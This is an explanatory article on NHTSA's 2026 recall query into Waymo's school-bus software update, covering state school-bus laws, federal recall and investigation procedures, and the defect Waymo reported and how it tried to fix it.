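# NHTSA's November 2026 recall query into Waymo's school bus fix

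## School bus law, vehicle recalls and Waymo's driving system

On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The agency is asking whether a software update stopped the cars from driving past school buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo installed the update in November 2025 and reported it as a recall that December.

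A recall query investigates a recall that a manufacturer has already made. Opening one is not a finding that the repair failed, as Bot Mutiny pointed out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The timing of the incidents prompted this query. Most of those NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was on every car, according to a Reuters story that Claims Journal ran as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Reuters cited 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and six by the public schools in Atlanta, Georgia, so the traffic laws of those two states matter most here.

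### Stopping for a school bus

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a folding stop sign that swings out from the driver's side while children board or leave. Each state has its own law on how drivers must respond to these signals. In Texas, section 545.066 of the *Transportation Code* requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a bus that has stopped for a student and is showing its signals. They must wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the signals are turned off.

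A car that stops for a school bus but sets off again while the lights are still flashing breaks the law, just like one that never slows down. Waymo's recall was for setting off too early.

According to guidance from Austin ISD, the city's independent school district, traffic in both directions must stop on two-lane streets and on four-lane streets without a median. A centre turning lane makes no difference, because under the Texas statute a left-turn lane expressly does not count as a divider. Oncoming drivers may continue only if a median or barrier separates the two directions, with a further exception for loading zones on controlled-access highways where pedestrians may not cross. A human driver or an automated system therefore has to recognise both the signals on the bus and what lies between the lanes.

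A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. A second within five years costs $1,000 to $2,000. Causing serious injury makes the offence a Class A misdemeanor.

Police officers cannot follow every bus, so much of the enforcement relies on cameras. In Austin, a camera system on the outside of the bus turns on when the stop arm extends. If a vehicle passes, the system records video and still images of the人car, its licence plate and the extended arm, and uploads them for processing. The school district's police staff review the footage and approve or reject the violation. If they approve it, the registered owner receives a notice with a $300 civil fine, and can pay it or contest it before a hearing officer. The civil fine is separate from the criminal offence and does not go on anyone's driving record.

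Such a citation therefore requires a working camera on the bus, an extended arm, a readable plate and a reviewer's approval. A car that passes while the red lights are flashing but before the arm is out may break the statute without triggering the camera. Austin's city council had allowed civil citations since 2016, but the district planned to have cameras on all its buses starting in the 2025–26 school year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. More cameras will produce more citations even if driving doesn't change, which is one reason to be careful with citation counts from that year.

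Georgia's rule is nearly the same. The Georgia Code's *Duty of driver of vehicle meeting or overtaking school bus* (2023) requires traffic in both directions to stop and stay stopped until the bus moves or its signals are turned off. It has no provision for the bus driver to signal traffic through. Oncoming cars are exempt only if a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier separates them from the bus. Georgia also exempted drivers across a turn lane until the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25* (2019) removed that wording.

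The fines differ more. The Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 409* (2024), known as Addy's Law, set a fine of at least $1,000, up to 12 months' confinement, or both, for a driver convicted after an ordinary traffic citation. For a camera violation, the owner pays a flat $1,000, more than three times Austin's fine, under the code as amended to July 2024.

### Who is driving

Both statutes refer to a driver or an operator, but a Waymo taxi can have nobody aboard in that role. Instead, an automated driving system (ADS) drives it. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the road, responding to events and deciding when to change lanes. The Texas definition excludes strategic decisions, such as choosing the destination.

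The cars in the query use the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS. Waymo classes it as Level 4 on the automation scale of the standards body SAE International, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set areas or conditions, and if something goes wrong it must bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over. Waymo does not need to put an employee in the car as a backup. NHTSA (2026) recorded that no safety operator was in the vehicle when one of Waymo's fifth-generation cars struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.

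A person elsewhere can still give a driverless car information or advice, which is called remote assistance. The ADS uses this input but keeps control of the car, whereas in remote driving that person would steer and brake.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was loading students. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Because the car had stopped correctly before a person gave the wrong answer, an explanation of why a Waymo car passed a bus has to consider the remote staff and how the software uses their replies, as well as how the software reads the scene.

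In Texas, an ADS is legally the operator of the vehicle while it is engaged, and police issue any citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorized by the state to run it. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) reported in December that Atlanta police had mailed Waymo six camera notices, each with a $1,000 fine. But the courts there in Georgia could not process ordinary traffic citations for autonomous vehicles, so an officer who saw a driverless car break the law and thought it deserved a ticket had to write a report instead.

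### What a recall involves

US carmakers can sell a new model without a government licence. They certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA enforces those standards afterwards. The agency also does not test and approve each release of driving software before it reaches the road.

In return, the law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it and remedy it free of charge, as NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains. A defect relates to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury when a crash happens, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo reported a defect in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing behind the school bus recall, although it stated there that the behaviour had caused no collisions.

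The manufacturer must file a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that requires it, within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that the safety defect existed. In the report, the manufacturer must explain how and when it found the problem, which vehicles are affected, what the danger is and how it proposes to fix the problem. It must then write to the owners within 60 days.

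Companies usually describe their recalls as "voluntary", as Waymo did here, meaning that they filed before NHTSA ordered them to. A company must still report a safety defect it knows of, and a recall can be called voluntary even when the government played a part. NHTSA had been investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses since October 2025. Most recalls happen without a formal order. In 2019 the agency processed 966 recalls, covering 38.6 million vehicles, and says that only 88 formal investigations were necessary.

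None of these duties depends on a mechanic or a replacement part. If the defect is in software, new software is the remedy, and sending it over the air is legally a recall, just as replacing a faulty airbag is. The recall form suits software a little awkwardly. Waymo listed its "5th Generation ADS" as the recalled equipment and entered the dates of two software releases, 20 August and 5 November 2025, where a parts maker would give the dates of manufacture. It put the share of units with the defect at 100 percent. That figure is often much lower for mechanical parts, because only some of a batch may be faulty, but every car running the same software release has the same flaw.

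Developers change driving software all the time, and they have to report a change only when it corrects a safety defect. The company makes that judgement first. Waymo had finished installing the school bus update before it decided to call the matter a recall. Vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman (2026) objected to this habit in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after a later Waymo recall. He asked why the company's quick fixes had not been recalls from the start, given that it ended up acknowledging safety defects, and whether it had made others that nobody outside had heard about. The second question is hard to answer from public records, since a company files a Part 573 report only for updates it regards as safety remedies.

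Waymo kept its service running through the recall, in which it updated the software in 3,067 vehicles, 172 more than the query now covers. The word "recall" also misleads people into thinking that the cars were taken out of service. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) wrongly reported that the recall had "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road". Officials in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend operations in school districts, but it declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

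Taking cars out of service is a separate step that a company can add if it thinks the danger warrants it. Waymo did something similar in 2026 because of how its cars behaved around construction zones. According to its recall report to NHTSA for that defect (Waymo, 2026), it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the software on 16 June, and started to return to the freeways on 25 June.

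### When the manufacturer owns every car

In an ordinary recall, manufacturers often have trouble tracing the current owners, some of whom bought the car second-hand, and persuading them to book a repair. Federal law requires the company to offer the remedy, but owners don't have to accept it. NHTSA therefore tracks the completion rate, the percentage of affected vehicles that have had the repair, and manufacturers must report it for at least six calendar quarters.

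Almost none of this applies to Waymo. It owns every car in the recall, so it had no other owners to notify and no dealers to supply, and it told NHTSA that no notifications or further recall schedule were needed. It installed the update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, and said the repair was complete when it filed its report on 10 December. When it recalled 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems over flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo (2026) similarly reported that all of them already had an interim remedy.

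This is mostly an advantage for road safety, because a carmaker with millions of customers can't realistically repair every vehicle in under two weeks. It also removes a common explanation for a defect that recurs after a recall, which is that the owner never brought the car in for repair. If Waymo's account of the rollout is right, any fifth-generation car that passed a stopped school bus after 17 November 2025 already had the update.

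Single ownership of the fleet limits what outsiders learn about defects. Recall letters go to vehicle owners, so the notice rules did not require one to be sent to passengers or school districts explaining what had gone wrong. Consumer complaints, which average more than 6,000 a month, are also one of NHTSA's main sources of information about defects. Anyone may file one, but a fleet with a single owner has no private owners to notice a problem and report it. Waymo's own monitoring, by contrast, picked up the first known case of the recalled behaviour, on 22 September 2025, in an encounter that never led to a citation.

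## What a recall query is and how it differs from a defect investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) looks for safety defects and oversees recalls. In a defect investigation, it tries to find out whether a vehicle has a safety defect. A recall query begins after a manufacturer has reported a defect. ODI then checks whether the remedy works, whether the recall covered all the affected vehicles and whether the owners received proper notice.

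ODI opened a defect investigation into Waymo in October 2025, and NHTSA has now opened a query into the recall that followed. In the query, NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that happened after the update, according to Claims Journal.

### From complaints to a formal investigation

ODI starts with consumer complaints and manufacturers' quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and property damage. It also receives field reports, in which a company's staff or dealers describe a failure in a vehicle already on the road. In 2019 it reviewed more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins, according to NHTSA. Other information comes from news stories, lawsuits, local governments and emergency services.

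These outside sources matter more for a fleet without private owners. Media reports prompted the October 2025 investigation of Waymo, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the short public document that opened the case.

Screeners review the data every day and discard anything unrelated to vehicle safety, such as complaints about seat upholstery. Investigators then supplement the remaining cases with crash databases, insurance records and comparisons with similar vehicles. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

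ODI uses a risk matrix to rank the problems it finds. The matrix is a grid that combines how severe a failure could be with how often it happens. Severity has five levels, which depend on the likely injury and on whether people in the vehicle would notice the fault, for example from a warning light or a strange noise. Frequency also has five levels, which ODI measures as a rate of incidents over a set period. Each square of the grid is green, yellow or red. A potentially fatal fault that people wouldn't notice is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at the other four. If they would notice it, the rating is green at the two lowest frequencies, yellow at the middle one and red at the two highest.

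ODI has separate matrices for particular hazards, such as loss of steering. The generic version fits driverless cars awkwardly because it defines detectability by what "a typical driver or occupant" would notice. A Waymo car has no driver and sometimes no occupant, and a child crossing in front of a bus can't see a warning on the car's dashboard. If the hazard is therefore treated as undetectable, driving past a loading school bus would score at least yellow, even if it happened very rarely. The matrix also groups incidents only if they appear to share a fault and a consequence. NHTSA has not yet established whether the incidents after Waymo's update share a cause with those before it.

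ODI's director decides whether to open an investigation after staff present candidates at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting. The colour of the risk score doesn't determine the decision, and even a red score doesn't require an investigation. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Transportation (DOT), NHTSA's parent department, reported in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) that 13 of 30 applicable investigations had no risk score in the database where it belonged.

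The auditors also selected the two issues with the highest priority scores in each of ODI's five investigative divisions. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of the ten, including three scored red. Outsiders therefore can't assume that ODI scored a risk as red because it opened an investigation, or that it considered the risk small because it didn't.

A new defect investigation normally starts as a preliminary evaluation (PE). ODI publishes an opening resume and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter of numbered questions the company is legally required to answer. In its letter to Waymo during the 2025 evaluation, NHTSA described one car that had driven around the front of a stopped bus near students getting off, but it defined the investigation as covering every vehicle in the United States with the fifth-generation ADS.

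If ODI needs more information or testing after that, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis (EA). Its engineers can then test vehicles at NHTSA's research centre in Ohio, run surveys or send questions to other manufacturers. When the evidence suggests a defect, the manufacturer usually files a recall before NHTSA makes a formal finding.

An early recall gets a remedy to the public sooner, but it can leave ODI knowing less about the defect. In one case that DOT OIG examined, the investigator didn't insist on a formal reply to an information request because the manufacturer had started a recall. The company supplied production volumes, warranty claims and complaints, but not the requested assessment of the defect or details of its design changes. The auditors warned that such informal arrangements could make it harder to understand a defect or judge how many vehicles a recall should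 cover.

### Three types of investigation compared

The table uses the target times that NHTSA currently gives.

| | Preliminary evaluation (PE) | Engineering analysis (EA) | Recall query (RQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there evidence of a safety defect? | Do further tests and analysis confirm a safety defect? | Was the remedy, scope or notice of an existing recall adequate? |
| Usual trigger | Complaints, manufacturer data, news reports or a successful petition | An earlier investigation that left questions open | Signs that a remedy is failing or that a recall missed affected vehicles |
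| Legal basis | Duty to report and remedy safety defects (49 U.S.C. 30118) | Duty to report and remedy safety defects (49 U.S.C. 30118) | Duty to repair adequately within a reasonable time (49 U.S.C. 30120(c)) and rules on notice (49 CFR Part 577) |
| Target time | 8 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| Possible results | Closure, a recall or an EA | Closure, a recall or a letter requesting one | Closure, a further recall or an EA |

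NHTSA's power to demand answers comes from 49 U.S.C. 30166. The statute lets the Secretary of Transportation require anyone to answer specific questions, under oath if necessary, and to produce records. *Q & A about Q’s*, an analysis by the advisory firm Stout, cites it as the basis for NHTSA's queries.

ODI also handles defect petitions, which anyone can file to ask NHTSA to investigate a possible defect. The agency aims to deal with them within four months. ODI opens a timeliness query to check whether a manufacturer reported a defect on time. It usually opens an audit query to check compliance with other reporting duties, as when NHTSA (2025) looked into late crash reports from Tesla.

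### Compliance or defect?

NHTSA classifies recall queries differently in two of its texts. Its 2020 guide to the process groups them with audit and timeliness queries under "administrative investigations", which examine whether a company has met its legal obligations. The agency's current web page lists them as defect investigations, along with preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses. Neither text explains the difference.

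Both labels make some sense. Whether a manufacturer has provided an adequate remedy is a question about its legal duties, but answering it takes engineering work to find out why repaired vehicles are still failing. NHTSA gives ODI the main responsibility for administrative investigations because of ODI's technical expertise, and ODI works on them with the agency's lawyers. DOT OIG treats both the recall query and the preliminary evaluation as a first stage of investigation, and notes that ODI follows the same process for both.

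The categories also overlap in practice. In August 2025 ODI opened an audit query into the effectiveness of a Kia recall over piston oil rings, according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025). By the definitions above, that seems to fit the recall query category. The 2020 guide allows for this, since a single administrative investigation can cover issues from several categories. The opening resume lists the issues under investigation, so it describes a case better than the category label does.

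Waymo should expect much the same procedure as in 2025, with an information request, an analysis of its answers and perhaps an upgrade. ODI has upgraded recall queries before, including one about Range Rover doors that opened while the vehicle was moving, which became an engineering analysis. The order of events in Waymo's case also has a precedent. After Ford recalled pickups whose tailgates opened while the vehicle was moving, ODI closed its preliminary evaluation and later opened a recall query into the remedy.

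In a preliminary evaluation, ODI has to work out whether the behaviour amounts to a safety defect. In this recall query, Waymo has already accepted in its recall report that driving past a stopped school bus may increase the risk of a collision compared with staying put, so NHTSA doesn't have to argue that point again.

Waymo's report covered only cars that set off again too early because the software judged they were in the way. If the later incidents had other causes, Waymo could argue that it had fixed the defect it reported and that these were separate problems. The mistaken answer from a remote assistance agent in Austin in January 2026 might be such a case. ODI would then be back to asking whether there was a defect, this time a new one. Legally, the distinction affects whether the old recall was inadequate or Waymo owes a new one.

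### What the law requires of a repair

Section 30120 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets a manufacturer choose whether to repair a defective vehicle, replace it or refund the purchase price, less an allowance for depreciation. If the manufacturer chooses repair and "the repair is not done adequately within a reasonable time", subsection (c) requires it to replace the vehicle with an identical or reasonably equivalent one or give a refund.

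Under the law, if an owner presents a car for repair and the manufacturer hasn't repaired it adequately within 60 days, that is prima facie evidence of failure to repair within a reasonable time. This evidence is enough to establish the failure unless the manufacturer can rebut it. The Secretary of Transportation can extend the 60-day period for good cause.

Section 30120 has no similar definition of "adequately." Engineers can often inspect a repaired mechanical part and test whether it still breaks. Driving software may handle most school buses correctly but fail in an unusual situation, and the section doesn't specify how many failures, if any, can remain after an adequate repair.

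Much of subsection (c) is written for manufacturers that have sold their cars, so it is a poor fit for Waymo, which owns every vehicle in its recall. For example, the 60-day period starts when someone presents the vehicle for repair, but nobody had to bring a Waymo car to a dealer. If installing the update counted as presentation, the 60 days ended on 16 January 2026 for the last cars updated. However, a presentation doesn't count if it comes before the date given in the manufacturer's recall notice, and Waymo sent no notices, so it could argue that the period never began. NHTSA could reply that a company with all its cars in its possession has less excuse for delay than one that has to wait for its customers.

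Replacement and refunds fit even less well. An ordinary carmaker has a strong reason to get the repair right if it might otherwise have to buy back thousands of cars, but Waymo owns its cars and would be paying the refund to itself. Waymo also filed the recall for its driving system as equipment, and subsection (c) provides only for replacement when a manufacturer fails to repair equipment. An "identical" replacement for faulty software would contain the same fault, so Waymo would need different software, which a further repair would provide anyway.

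The Secretary can also order a manufacturer to speed up a slow recall if there is a risk of serious injury or death. Under the law, the manufacturer would do this by adding sources of parts or repair shops. Waymo needed neither, and the doubt is about whether its update worked.

Section 30120 requires a rental company that receives a recall notice to stop renting out the affected cars until they have had the remedy. The company has 24 hours to comply, or 48 if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. It may still rent out cars with a temporary fix that removes the danger while it waits for the permanent one. The section has no specific rule for a company that makes a driving system and runs its own taxis with it.

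Subsection (e) applies more readily to Waymo because it doesn't depend on there being a customer to compensate. It allows the Secretary to hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer "has reasonably met the remedy requirements", and any interested person can apply for one. If the manufacturer is found not to have met them, the Secretary must order it to take specified action. So Waymo's duty to repair its cars adequately is still enforceable, even though the refund rule has little force against it.

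### How often NHTSA opens recall queries

Stout counted 67 recall queries involving the major makers of light vehicles between 2000 and mid-2015, or about four a year. They became less common over that period, with 53 before 2009 and 14 in the following six and a half years. Stout saw signs that NHTSA was starting to use queries more, with three recall queries in the first half of 2015. Its figures are approximate, and it gives the total for recall, audit and equipment queries as 77 in one place and 80 in another.

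Case numbers give a rough idea of how many recall queries NHTSA has opened in recent years, because the agency appears to number each type of investigation in order within a year. RQ25005, opened on 11 December 2025 according to NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), was probably the fifth recall query of that year. Waymo's, RQ26006, would be the sixth of 2026. Unlike Stout's count, these numbers aren't limited to the major carmakers.

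ODI opens five or six recall queries a year, roughly one for every 200 recalls. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 1,008 recalls and 38 new investigations of all types from April 2025 to March 2026.

That makes the Waymo query unusual, but it doesn't mean that all the other remedies work. NHTSA generally doesn't question a manufacturer's choice of remedy unless it has reason to think it inadequate, according to DOT OIG's *NHTSA’s Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018). The auditors found that ODI hadn't clearly justified its decisions on whether to investigate concerns about a recall's remedy or scope. A manager in one of ODI's engineering divisions told them that his staff and the recall staff rarely coordinated.

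NHTSA says it opens few investigations in general because regular talks with manufacturers now lead them to recall vehicles earlier, without a formal case. This is plausible for new defects but less reassuring about failed remedies, because ODI first needs some sign that a repair isn't working. In Austin, the school district had documented violations that ODI could compare with the date of Waymo's update, but many faulty repairs won't leave such a clear record.

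### Missed deadlines

NHTSA's eight-month target for recall queries is fairly new. At the time of the 2023 audit, ODI aimed to finish preliminary evaluations and recall queries within 120 days and engineering analyses within 365. ODI missed its targets in 26 of 27 randomly sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019, and in seven of eight from 2021.

In the older sample, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, engineering analyses for 1,001 and recall queries for 488. Eleven of the 27 investigations were still open when the auditors did their analysis, so their final durations must have been longer. The recall query average is also based on very few cases, since the audit lists only three from those years.

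Preliminary evaluations in the 2021 sample averaged 296 days, less than half as long. This is weak evidence of improvement because the auditors chose those eight cases instead of drawing them at random, half were still open, and none was a recall query. Extra staff had not led to more investigations either. The divisions the auditors counted grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while ODI went from opening about 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year to about 17 and four.

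ODI staff blamed delays on limited resources, internal reviews and manufacturers' requests for more time, among other things. Some delays came from poor communication. In April 2021, ODI's leaders agreed to give one manufacturer an extension but didn't tell the investigator. ODI drafted the paperwork only in October, four months after the company's answers had been due. DOT OIG also checked 13 preliminary evaluations and found that seven lacked at least one document that should have been on NHTSA's website. Such gaps could make it harder for outsiders to follow a case like Waymo's.

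In its reply to the audit, NHTSA argued that missing internal deadlines didn't show that its safety work was inadequate. It can press a manufacturer to act while an investigation is still open, and it sometimes keeps one open to see whether a recall remedy works. It also said it had revised its targets. The current ones are about twice as long for recall queries and about 50% longer for engineering analyses, so ODI could meet them more often without working faster.

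ODI finished one recent recall query within eight months. It opened RQ25002, about failures after an earlier recall, on 30 June 2025 and closed it on 12 December, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025). That took 165 days, longer than the old 120-day target. If ODI meets its current target with Waymo, it will finish by early July 2027.

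## The defect Waymo recalled and the software change meant to fix it

Waymo issued recall 25E084 because its cars could drive past a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. The company explained the fault and the software update in its Part 573 report.

### How the fault worked

Waymo designs its ADS to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If a robotaxi is standing where a city bus needs to pull out, for example, it should move. When a school bus is loading children, however, the car has to stay where it is. Waymo described how these two aims came into conflict:

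1. The car stopped, or was slowing to a stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software calculated that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It put clearing the way ahead of staying still.
4. The car drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

A car with this fault had therefore detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes similar behaviour in a video from Austin on 14 November 2025. The car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road.

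Waymo told the Austin station KXAN that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. It also pointed out in its recall report that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as a car passed a bus. This should make a collision less likely, but a bus can hide a child until the last moment, and a car that stays stopped doesn't have to detect the child in time.

### The August software release

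The features for clearing the way existed before the fault. According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the driverless software released on 20 August 2025, which the company deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do.

Waymo didn't explain why better or worse predictions would matter here. The likely reason is that a waiting car is only in a school bus's way if the bus is about to move. If the software wrongly predicts that a bus stopped at the kerb will pull away, it would treat the waiting car as an obstacle. On this reading, the software already ranked clearing the way above staying still before August, but the ranking caused no known trouble until the new predictions made it apply.

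Some of the violations may predate the August release, in which case this explanation doesn't cover them. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with their stop arms out, which suggests that some cars had been doing so before. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in the city since May. If the first was in May, as the wording suggests, it happened about three months before the release. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that Austin's videos cover a period starting on 19 August, the day before the release, but didn't date each one.

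Waymo also didn't publish the rates or say whether it had measured them per mile or per school bus encountered. Schools had just reopened after the summer, so a rate per mile could have risen because there were more school buses on the road. A rise in the rate per encounter would be better evidence that the new software caused it.

### From the first event to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the fault. The first of the 12 citations it linked to the fault came on 25 September.

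Engineers diagnosed the problem in October and wrote a software change. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, a correction sent out ahead of the normal software schedule. The committee also began analysing how much risk the behaviour posed. Waymo installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

In response to the federal investigation that opened on 17 October, a Waymo spokesperson said the company had already made updates to improve its cars' performance and planned more, according to TechInformed's *U.S. opens probe after Waymo driverless car passes stopped school bus*. The recall report lists no update before 5 November, so it is unclear what the earlier updates did or whether they were related to this fault.

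On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) that it had made "certain software updates". Austin ISD replied on 20 November in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had happened since 5 November and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But the latest violation it had recorded was on 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the hotfix. Some or all of the cars involved may have been running the old software, so these violations are weaker evidence against the remedy than any after 17 November.

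NHTSA had also raised the idea of a recall before Waymo made its "voluntary" decision to file one. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), ODI's director Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had developed an appropriate software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later, on 2 December. Waymo might still have done so if NHTSA hadn't asked.

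The board had considered, among other factors, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios. Its recall report did not include a rate of illegal passes for its cars or for human drivers.

The form gives a submission date of 10 December, but a copy of NHTSA's recall listing, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), says the agency received the report on 8 December. Counting from the board's decision, Waymo's five working days to file ended on 9 December, so the report was either on time or a day late. A bigger question is whether the five days should have started earlier, because Waymo had known the cause since October and had considered it urgent enough for a hotfix.

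Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault. The 3,067 vehicles it listed were all the cars capable of driverless operation that had the affected software, and most of them may never have passed a school bus illegally. The 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, are about half of the 25 violations that the Austin and Atlanta school systems had recorded by mid-November. Waymo didn't identify the 12 individually, so the public can't tell whether it left out the others because they had different causes or for some other reason, such as missing paperwork.

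### What the update changed

The main change, as Waymo described it, is that the ADS no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out. If the two conflict, the car should now stay stopped.

Waymo didn't say that it had also reversed the August change to the predictions. If it hadn't, the software may still sometimes predict that a car is in a school bus's way, but that prediction should no longer make the car move. The new ranking is a sensible fix for the reported fault because it works even when a prediction is wrong, but it applies only if the software detects that the bus's signals are on.

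The release also contained "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo mentioned twice in its report but didn't describe. They might have improved how cars recognise the signals, or been minor. Since Waymo installed them together with the main change, a later fall in violations wouldn't show which change had worked, and a new kind of error wouldn't necessarily come from the change in ranking. Waymo presumably didn't think any of the enhancements corrected a separate safety defect, because it would have had to report that defect too.

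Waymo also revealed little about testing. It wrote that installation followed "successful validation", but didn't say how many school bus encounters it had tested, what counted as a pass or whether it had recreated the known violations. The first cars received the hotfix six days after the committee's decision, although engineers may have started testing it earlier in October.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), described in general terms how the company evaluates its system in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee. He said Waymo uses simulation, closed-course tests and real-world driving, and applies 12 evaluation methods, each with its own acceptance criteria. A steering committee combines the results and makes a recommendation to the Safety Board, which consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of Waymo's co-chief executives.

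Peña told the senators that Waymo issues no software updates without this review. But when Waymo described the hotfix, it said only that the Field Safety Committee had decided to deploy it. It first mentioned the Safety Board when describing the recall decision, which came after every car had the update. The board may well have approved the hotfix, but Waymo didn't report that it had.

### The Atlanta incident

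The incident that prompted NHTSA's October investigation is harder to match to the recalled fault. It happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening resume for that investigation. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm extended. The crossing control arm is a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for its driver to see them.

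A Waymo car with no safety operator approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then turned briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, left across the front, and left again to drive along the bus's whole left side. It passed the crossing control arm near students who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm. A mobile phone video of the incident went viral.

Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car. It also said the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation. The news report *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* added that the company didn't immediately answer when asked whether the car could see the students or the crossing control arm.

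The recalled fault might explain what happened. The car stopped and then moved while the bus's signals were still on, soon after Waymo broadly deployed the August release. The car was also near the front of the bus, where the software could easily have calculated that the car was blocking the way.

But the fault Waymo reported involves a car that is yielding to a school bus. If the car in Atlanta couldn't detect the signals, it may have stopped only because a large vehicle was in front of it, and then steered around the bus as it would around a parked lorry. The new ranking wouldn't prevent that, since it applies only when the software has detected that the signals are on.

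Waymo's account also explains the start of the manoeuvre better than the end. From the right, the bus could have hidden the stop arm on its left side. But the car still didn't stop after it had turned across the front of the bus and was heading towards the arm. It may have failed to detect the arm even at close range. Or it may have detected the arm and kept going to get out of the bus's way, which would fit the recalled fault.

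The Atlanta incident happened on the same date as the first known event in Waymo's chronology, but they may not be the same event. NHTSA, citing a media report, wrote that the Atlanta car initially stopped. Waymo, which didn't give a location, wrote that its car slowed to 5 mph and that it found the event through its own monitoring. If both accounts describe the same car, Waymo eventually attributed the Atlanta incident to the recalled fault, and its first explanation was incomplete. If there were two incidents that day, Waymo didn't explain the Atlanta one in its recall report.

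### What the recall's description leaves out

Waymo's description of the defect covers cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a school bus and then set off again. In some of the Austin videos, according to NewsNation, cars drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. Passing the second arm might be the defect Waymo described, but passing the first suggests that the software recognised the signals too late or responded slowly.

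The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that videos of the six Atlanta cases show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times to go around a school bus. This sounds like overtaking from behind, where a waiting car would rarely be in the bus's way, so the reported fault isn't the obvious explanation. It is still possible, because the software could have miscalculated or another priority vehicle could have been waiting behind the car.

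Waymo reported a possible recognition failure in a later recall, which concerned cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said this could happen because the software wrongly put avoiding other hazards first or failed to recognise the construction zone. In the school bus recall, it reported only a problem of priorities. Its engineers may have checked for recognition failures around school buses and found none, but Waymo didn't mention such a check.

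NHTSA has described the problem more broadly. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers cars passing, for whatever reason, a school bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing, including a bus whose stop arm was only starting to extend.

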